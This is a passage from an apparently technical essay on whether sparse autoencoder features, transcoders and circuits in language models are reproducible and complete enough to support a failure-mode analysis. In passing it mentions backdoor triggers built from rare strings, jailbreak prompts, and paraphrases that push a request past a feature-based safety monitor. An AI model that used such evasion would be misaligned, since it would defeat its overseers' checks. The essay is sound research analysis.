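Merging the worksheets would leave the analysts with an incomplete list. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore vary widely in how often they recur, from almost every run to almost none.

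### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual features by training 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They used a simpler matching rule, in which a feature reappears in another run if any feature there has a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The reappearance probability of feature i is then

pᵢ = (number of other runs that contain a match for feature i) / 95

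The average was about 0.75. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8 to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Judging by their descriptions, unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and their uses, such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones.

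This is more encouraging for an FMEA than the Llama result, because it suggests that nearly every analyst would find the same 8,000 or so features in GPT-2 and that these features matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues found structure in the unstable features too. Those from different runs lie in much the same subspace, a smaller set of directions within the activation space, but each run divides it up differently.

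For example, suppose one run places three features in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another run places them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest features from different runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no features match, but both sets can describe every point in the plane. For a point at 30 degrees, one unit from the centre, the first run uses its features at 0 and 120 degrees, with activations of 1.15 and 0.58. The second run uses its features at 60 and 300 degrees, with the same activations. Both descriptions are exact and have the same sparsity penalty, so the training objective favours neither.

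The two worksheets would differ in what counts as a single failure. One unit of the feature at 0 degrees equals the sum of one unit each of the features at 60 and 300 degrees. If the first analyst records that one feature is spuriously active, the second has to record two simultaneous failures, which an ordinary FMEA doesn't cover.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a plane. They recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. They say this shows how instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

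### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

The two figures measure nearly the same thing. If features reappear with an average probability of 0.75, one run should contain matches for about 75% of another run's features. The gap between them must come mostly from differences in the models, the SAEs and the matching rule.

The rule used by Gerasimov and colleagues is looser, because it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same one. Allowing shared matches made little difference, since the set of matched features stayed almost the same when they switched to one-to-one pairing. A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard, because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, at which two directions share only about half of their squared length. However, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that features matched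 at this threshold usually do behave alike. The activations of stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their matches, and almost no correlation with those of their second-best matches.

The SAE's settings have a larger effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they made the dictionary larger or let more features be active at once, and more overlap when they trained for longer. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three settings on Pythia-70M. With 64 features active per token, 64% of the features reappeared in both other runs, compared with only 3.4% when 256 were active. Most features in the dictionaries with 256 active were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

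The effect of dictionary size on feature stability varies between models. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 8% to 5%. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%. An analyst therefore can't assume that a figure measured on one model holds for another.

Transcoders, the dictionaries used to build attribution graphs, have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, 9,800 of them reappeared in the other run. When each had a million, only 22,000 did, so most of the added features appeared in only one run.

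| Study | Model and location | Features in dictionary | Counts as the same feature if | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder both match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder both match | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder matches | 75% on average |
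| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, 64 active | 8,192 | Decoder matches in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, 256 active | 8,192 | Decoder matches in both other runs | 3.4% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 32,000 | Encoder and decoder both match | 30% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 1 million | Encoder and decoder both match | 2% |

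Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined which transcoder features recurred across seeds. In the smaller dictionary, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In another TopK transcoder for the same layer, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions, which would explain why a new seed produces different ones. This explanation doesn't fit their JumpReLU transcoder, where most active features had moved far. An analyst who kept only the reproducible rows of a transcoder worksheet would therefore keep mainly rows about neurons, which can be found without a transcoder.

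Some of the disagreement between attribution graphs may also arise because a TopK SAE sets every feature below its cutoff to zero, even those that just miss it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, transferred graphs between SAEs trained with different seeds. Much of a graph disappeared when each SAE kept only its own selected features, and the missing part lay on features just below the cutoff. An item missing from the second worksheet may therefore still be in the second dictionary, with a slightly lower score.

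### Splitting, composition and absorption

Even if every seed gave the same result, someone would still have to choose the dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A hardware parts list comes close to being canonical at a given level of detail. Leask and colleagues show that SAE dictionaries are often neither complete nor atomic.

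One test of completeness is to add features one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE trained on the same model. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. When GPT-2 small dictionaries of increasing size were compared, from 768 to 12,288 features, the larger dictionary in each comparison contained both kinds.

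Many of the duplicates come from feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

An FMEA analyst might accept this, since the Department of Defense's indenture levels already allow one worksheet to list a circuit board and another its resistors. But each resistor belongs to only one board, while some features in large dictionaries combine several features from small ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination. If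 "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, the small dictionary represents a blue square with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. The larger one can use a single "blue square" feature with an activation of 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combination, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

Suppose the network fails to register blue. The small worksheet would show one absent feature, while the large one could show three, for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, with no indication that they share a cause. The analyst also can't arrange the two worksheets as levels of one hierarchy, because "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square".

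Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real model by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend either looking for them in other ways or choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task.

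Feature absorption, a problem described by Chanin and colleagues, could produce false entries in a worksheet. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may stay off for "lion" because the specific one already covers it. An analyst would then record the L feature as absent, although the model may have represented the first letter. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the differences between seeds, because longer training increases absorption but makes dictionaries more alike.

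### Good descriptions of random networks

Checking which dictionary has features that make sense doesn't settle which one is right. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the active tokens in other examples were marked correctly.

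For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while a control that replaced every token with fresh noise scored close to chance. The descriptions of the random networks' features can be accurate because even a random network turns the word "lion" into a consistent pattern of activations, which an SAE can learn to detect. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks usually responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

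*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares results like this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons. The paper recommends that interpretability researchers also run their methods on randomized networks, and accept a finding only if it differs from the results on those networks.

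When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, many features still had high-scoring descriptions, but the share of stable features, those that reappear in separately trained SAEs, fell sharply. A feature that reappears therefore deserves more trust than one that only has a good description. Reappearance doesn't show that the feature is a working part of the network, though, since later layers may never use it.

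*Dead Salmons* also distinguishes chance variation between runs from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The two sets of features in the plane are an example, as are the several circuits that researchers can find for one behaviour. More data reduces chance variation but can't resolve non-identifiability. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased their SAEs' training data to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%.

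### Making dictionaries agree

The simplest remedy is to choose a more reproducible kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that with the original ReLU design, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But at similar sparsity, this SAE explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK. An analyst who chose it would get a more repeatable list of features, but the list would leave out more of what the network does. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than the standard SAE in the settings they chose.

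Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change how the encoder and decoder fit together. Let eᵢ be the pattern that feature i reads and dᵢ the direction it writes. Ordinary training leaves the relation between them free, and in many features they are almost perpendicular. Aligned training requires

eᵢ · dᵢ = 1

for every feature. Leaving aside biases, this means that if the activation vector is exactly dᵢ, the feature has an activation of 1 and its output is dᵢ again. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained this way with different seeds were more alike than ordinary ones throughout training. They also reconstructed the activations better and had almost no features that never activate. The measure of similarity was an average over all features, however, and it can rise without any more features reaching the threshold of 0.7. The method has also been tried only on two fairly small models.

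Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAE training runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. Even with a modest number of source SAEs, it had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. It did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. Some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

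Predicting which features are stable takes less compute. Lim and colleagues did this using six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most useful single statistic was how closely a feature is surrounded by others in the dictionary. To their surprise, features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones. An analyst could use these predictions to decide which rows to check first, but not to certify individual rows, because the method misranks about one pair in eight.

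Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the model's activations. They reported much more stable dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung object that the runs being compared all started with their directions at the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When two archetypal SAEs started from different random directions in Pythia-160M, the average distance between their dictionaries (one minus the cosine) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to about 0.17.

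Brzozowski and Chung also gave ordinary SAEs the shared starting point and trained them without the archetypal constraint. These SAEs ended up closer together than archetypal SAEs did, with a distance of 0.11 rather than 0.17, so the shared start seems to explain the stability. Brzozowski and Chung have a rival method, and they tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, without trying other settings, but the comparison is good evidence within those limits.

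A standards body could prescribe a seed, a training text and a dictionary size so that every analyst gets the same list of features. Analysts could then compare findings as easily as engineers who use the same part numbers. But their agreement would come from the standard, so it would not be evidence that the network computes with those features.

### What could go in the item column

If an analyst listed only the stable features, laboratories could recognise each other's items and pool their failure records. The list would still depend on the size and sparsity of the dictionary, since a combination such as "blue square" can be perfectly stable across seeds. It would also omit everything the unstable features represent, so it would not meet the coverage premise.

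Whole subspaces are a better choice when they are small and have a clear function. The ring of weekdays described earlier, for example, stays the same item whichever features a particular run finds there. The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2's unstable features is far larger, with an effective dimension, by their measure, of 450 to 500 out of 768 for the whole residual stream. A single row for all of it would be little better than the generic "unknown failure mode" in FMEAs of perception software. To get useful items, an analyst would have to divide it into small subspaces that each have a function and reappear in every run.

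Leaving out the unstable features could cause the analysis to miss a failure. These features have little effect on GPT-2's predictions when averaged over ordinary text, but a rare feature could determine the output whenever it is active and still barely change that average. Most unstable features respond to odd strings of letters, and an attacker could use such a string as the secret trigger for a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only when it receives that string.

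Finding these features by repetition takes many runs. An analyst needs three runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a feature that appears in 75% of runs, but 59 runs for one that appears in 5%. A run without the feature may still represent the same information through a combination of other features. In that case, the hazard is split across several rows of the worksheet.

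## What the learned features leave out

A list of features might be too short to satisfy the coverage premise even if every laboratory could reproduce it. Interpretability researchers also wanted a complete list. In 2022, Anthropic's early work on superposition described the hope, now known as enumerative safety, that listing every feature in a model would let researchers rule out dangerous ones.

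### From a complete list to a safety claim

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) notes that a claim such as "this model will never manipulate us" covers every possible input, while machine learning normally measures average performance on a sample. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might help researchers support such claims by giving them "a hook to enumerate over", because anything the model did would have to involve features in that set. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

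FMEA relies on the same kind of completeness argument, in which an assessor trusts the worksheet because the drawings list every part. But an FMEA analyst works out how each part could fail, whereas enumerative safety in its simplest form only involves checking whether a dangerous part exists. A language model almost always has one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and they warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them. The 2022 work had already suggested a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. To support that claim, researchers would need a complete list of features and a reliable account of their connections, just as an FMEA analyst needs for parts.

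*9.5 Critiques of Interpretability* challenges the localization premise by arguing that risk often comes from high-level behaviours and not from single features. A more basic problem for coverage is that the dictionary of features is learned from a sample of text, whereas the drawings of a circuit board come from its designers. Features are included in the dictionary because they reduce the average error on that sample.

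### Measuring what is missing

The most common measure is the share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. If h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, then

unexplained share = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

For the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, of up to 34 million features, this share was at most 35%.

The missing part of an activation can matter even when its share is low. In the earlier two-number SAE example, the activation was (1.3, 1.4), the reconstruction was (1.14, 1.52), and the error was (0.16, −0.12). The error's squared length is only about 1% of the activation's. Suppose a later neuron has input weights (4, −3). It receives 4 × 1.3 − 3 × 1.4 = 1.0 from the real activation but 4 × 1.14 − 3 × 1.52 = 0 from the reconstruction, so everything this neuron uses is in the error.

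SAEs can also learn many features for activity that has little effect on the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an SAE that had 593 features near one high-variance direction, although replacing that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the output as well as later activations had two features there.

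Explained variance can also mislead because some models produce a few enormous activation values, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction holds 99.89% of the variance at the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, so even a bad reconstruction of everything else hardly affects the score. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, which is only about 0.04% of the total.

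A more direct measure is how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace its activations with the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan report both measures:

| Model | Variance missed | Missed outside the dominant direction | Model's own loss | Loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14% | 3.96 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 26% | 2.73 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 2.51 | 0.12 |
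| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28% | 2.97 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 22% | 2.88 | 0.08 |

Across the nine models measured this way, the added loss ranged from 0.08 to 0.24, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 8 to 21%. The dictionaries were small, with at most 16,384 features, and each covered a single layer. Larger dictionaries do better, but each doubling helps only a little. On GPT-2, doubling the number of features reduced the share missed outside the dominant direction from 14.9% to 13.1%.

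Delisle and Tan partly fix the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In Qwen this cut the missing share from 33% to 22% and the added loss by 44%, but in the other models the missing share fell by less than 5%. Some published dictionaries already avoid most of the problem by rescaling the activations. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, the share missing outside the dominant direction is still about twice the total missing share.

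Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage called loss recovered, which compares using the reconstruction with removing the activation. The result therefore depends on how the researcher removes the activation. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.1 with the reconstruction, 13.0 with the activation set to zero and 5.0 with it set to its average. The same SAE then recovers 99% of the loss if the baseline is zero and 95% if the baseline is the average.

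For an attribution graph, the equivalent measure is the share of influence that comes from error nodes, which represent what the features fail to reproduce. The unexplained share grows with each step back from the output. Suppose error nodes supply 10% of the influence on every node in a graph. An analyst who traces the output back through five steps can account for 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what determined it. The other 41% comes from error nodes along the way, which have no description or identified cause.

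### Whether larger dictionaries would find the rest

In 2024 researchers had reason to hope that larger dictionaries would solve the problem. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Up to 90% of the features in very large dictionaries can stop activating, but OpenAI's improved training kept that share to 7%.

The same year, Engels and colleagues studied the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which they called dark matter. They found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of this error. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the error has structure, but it need not consist of undiscovered features. If an SAE understated every activation by a tenth, a linear function would predict the error perfectly even if the SAE had missed no features.

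Researchers can properly test a feature dictionary's coverage only where they already know what it should contain. Chess is one such case, because the position of every piece is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a test by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained to predict chess moves. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 when a single feature had to identify each property, and 0.85 when several features could be combined to rebuild the board. The dictionaries therefore captured only part of the information that the model represented.

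Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Two common types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, explained 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Other types found up to 43%. The artificial directions were independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, an analyst who knew only the 71% figure would greatly overestimate how complete the list of features was.

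### A concept too rare to earn an entry

Templeton and colleagues found the same bias towards frequent concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever activated. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million features ever activated, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million words or tokens.

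Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check prescriptions, and a common painkiller is deadly to people with an inherited disorder that appears once in every billion tokens of training text. Templeton and colleagues' estimate implies that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one that represents only this disorder. That is about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

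The training objective favors common features over rare ones that remove equally large errors, and it can favor them even when the errors they remove are much smaller. A feature lowers the average error by the fraction of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by the error it removes on each. If a feature for the disorder removes an error of size 1 on one token in a billion, it lowers the average by 10⁻⁹. A feature that removes an error of only 0.001, but on one token in a thousand, lowers the average by 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training keeps the common feature.

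Coverage measures would not reveal the gap either. Suppose that when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the model no longer gives the warning, and the probability it assigns to the correct next word falls from 0.9 to 0.0001. The loss on that word rises by 9.1, but averaged over a billion tokens the rise is 0.0000000091, almost nine million times smaller than the lowest added loss in the table. Yet the disorder would come up about once a day in a service that processed a billion tokens a day, and far more often in a hospital that specialises in blood diseases.

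Even without a feature for the disorder, the dictionary may represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Features for inherited diseases, enzymes and anaemia might identify the disorder in the same way. The FMEA would then have a row for each of those three features but none for the combination that identifies the disorder, and none of the three would have "patient receives a fatal drug" as an obvious end effect.

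An analyst can also train a dictionary on medical text, where the disorder is more common. This should help when the analyst knows which subject to worry about, but a claim of completeness also has to cover the subjects that nobody thought of.

### Simple probes and harmful intent

Rarity can't explain every omission. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of methods for detecting whether a user intends harm, a property any safety worksheet would need. They compared SAE features with a linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and classifies the prompt by the total.

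The detectors' training set contained about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks. The test prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, for example because they asked for synonyms of the words in a harmful request.

The linear probe scored a random harmful prompt from the new test set above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them well but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

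Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction to test whether the dictionary as a whole had kept the relevant information. The score fell by only 0.002 on test prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on the new prompts, where the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The omission was nearly invisible until the researchers changed the kind of prompt, as an attacker would.

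They had expected the opposite result, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. One explanation they suggest is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would lack a feature for it. Another is that the SAE missed or distorted the concepts involved. Either way, an analyst searching the dictionary would not find a single feature to label "user intends harm".

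The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because their features had helped the researchers notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting misuse of biology.

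But other results were mostly negative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Ordinary probes did better on average in every condition, and adding SAE probes to them did not consistently help. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for practical tasks. After these and similar findings, the DeepMind team deprioritized basic SAE research.

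An analyst could add the probe's direction to the worksheet as an extra item, but only after showing that the model uses it, since a probe can detect information that has no effect on the output. The larger difficulty is that someone has to think of harmful intent as a hazard and collect examples of it before training the probe, but a parts list is supposed to reveal hazards the analyst had not thought of.

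### Features that change when the wording does

A learned feature can be on the list and still be absent when an analyst looks for it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a pathogen. The most active features concern biological cultures, and a safety monitor using them would block the request. After a small change of wording, the top features concern workplace culture, and the monitor would let the request through.

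They measured this in five model families by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. Their score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the two lists contain 25 distinct features and the score is 15/25, or 0.6. The minor paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, and for the major ones a language model rewrote the sentence. The table gives scores for SAEs, averaged over each model's layers, with the approximate number of features kept.

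| Model | Minor paraphrase | Major paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.13 (5 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (18 of 20) | 0.54 (14 of 20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 (16 of 20) | 0.44 (12 of 20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (16 of 20) | 0.42 (12 of 20) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 (13 of 20) | 0.20 (7 of 20) |

Transcoders changed by similar amounts in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2 they changed much less than the SAEs, and in Gemma 2 2B they changed much more.

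Some of this change may be correct, because a faithful description of a model should change when the model's computation does, and GPT-2 predicts a different next token after 21% of the minor paraphrases. The scores therefore measure how reliable a reading of the features is, not how much the dictionary leaves out.

To separate the dictionary's errors from the model's own changes, Ladner and Althoff looked for the largest possible difference between the two. They took a region of activations around a sentence, large enough to include its paraphrases, and asked for the smallest δ such that

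‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the region

‖ ‖∞ means the largest difference between two vectors in any single entry. For an SAE, the two vectors are the activation and its reconstruction. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and a formal proof gives an upper bound. In GPT-2 both bounds grow in later layers, so the increase in δ there is not just the result of a weak proof method.

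This kind of bound suits an FMEA better than an average does, because an average can obscure a rare bad case inside the region. Ladner and Althoff lowered the bound by about 90% by retraining an SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the worst case. The new SAE also used 81% fewer features at a time, about 14 on average. But only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region, which Ladner and Althoff attribute mainly to GPT-2's own instability.

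The guarantee holds for one layer at a time and for sentences close to one that the analyst has chosen. For that SAE, the regions would have to be about five times larger before the researchers could link the layers into a proof about the whole model. They also warn that a faithful dictionary can still miss an unsafe feature. A small δ limits the reconstruction error, but a later neuron may depend on that error, as the neuron that read the pattern (4, −3) did.

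### Giving the error its own row

A defender of learned features can reply that nothing is really missing. The features and the error together add up to the exact activation, so an analyst can list the error as one more item and the worksheet is complete. Attribution graphs already treat it this way. For the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, such a row could read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Reconstruction error at the middle layer |
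| Function | Carries whatever the dictionary does not represent |
| Failure mode | Unknown |
| Size | 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction |
| End effect | Removing it raises the average loss by 0.12; effect on any particular behaviour unknown |
| Detection | Alarm if the error is larger than it was in testing |
| Severity | The same as the worst hazard in the product |

This is more informative than the "unknown failure mode" in FMEAs of perception software because it includes measurements. An analyst can also remove the error on prompts that matter, such as dangerous requests, and check whether the model still refuses them. If it does, the error is probably not essential to refusing similar prompts. Otherwise, the dictionary is missing something the refusal depends on.

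The alarm on the size of the reconstruction error is also worth having, but it would miss many cases. The dictionary leaves out a large part of the activation even on ordinary text, so the threshold has to be high. A prompt about the rare blood disorder might produce an error of normal size but in an unusual direction.

An assessor also can't use the row for the arithmetic that makes a hardware worksheet convincing. The failure modes listed for the film resistor cover 99.8% of recorded failures, so the assessor can see how little remains. The 33% in the row for Qwen is a share of variance. That variance could account for almost none of the model's failures or for most of them, and finding out would require collecting the model's errors and tracing where each one began.

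## Whether circuits account for a model's errors

Under the localization premise, each failure of a network comes from a deviation in one or a few units. To test this, researchers need a behaviour whose parts they already know and a set of the model's own mistakes. The best-studied case is a narrow sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, each sentence names two people and repeats the name of the giver, and the model has to supply the name of the receiver. For example, GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the receiver's name a higher probability than the giver's 99.3% of the time.

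To find out how, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends along chosen routes only. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that detects the repeated name, excludes it, and outputs the other one.

| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the giver to the word after the name's first appearance |
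| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal, at the name's second appearance, that it has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S stands for subject, the giver) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
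| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are knocked out |

This is about as close as interpretability research has come to an engineer's parts list. Each group has a function from which an analyst can derive failure modes. If the S-inhibition heads send too weak a signal, for instance, the analyst would expect the name movers to attend to John and the model to answer "John". The backup name movers belong in the worksheet's column for safety devices. But Wang and colleagues identified the heads by their average effect on a task that the model almost always gets right, so the circuit might explain the model's successes but not its failures.

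### The same circuit on right and wrong answers

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of their 100,000 test sentences. They ran each of four circuits with the rest of the model ablated, and measured how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model, separately for the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong. The table gives the results when they replaced the ablated activations with averages.

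| Circuit | Size | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The last three come from automated methods. Zhang and colleagues set these methods to match the model's whole output distribution, including its wrong answers, but the methods still missed most of the errors.

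There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error gives the right answer. When GPT-2 small gets a sentence wrong, the hand-found circuit usually gets it right, and in those cases the circuit can't explain the error.

An average score almost completely hides the circuit's failure to reproduce many of the model's errors. The hand-found circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956, where 1 would match the full model. It makes the same choice as the model on about 98.8% of all sentences, and reproducing every error as well would raise that figure only to 99.5%. An imaginary circuit that always gave the right name, and so explained no errors, would agree with the model on 99.1% of sentences, more than the real one does. A failure analysis has to explain the remaining 0.9%, where the model gives the wrong name, although someone who only wants to know how GPT-2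 small does the task can reasonably ignore it.

The gap between how well a circuit reproduces right answers and how well it reproduces errors depends on the ablation method and the task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with values from another sentence, the hand-found circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on right answers dropped to 91.2%. In the Docstring task, a four-layer transformer predicts the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, and it gets about 35% of the test prompts wrong. One EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and only 65.6% of the right answers. So circuits don't always reproduce right answers better than errors, though this one missed about a third of both.

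### Rare errors and near ties

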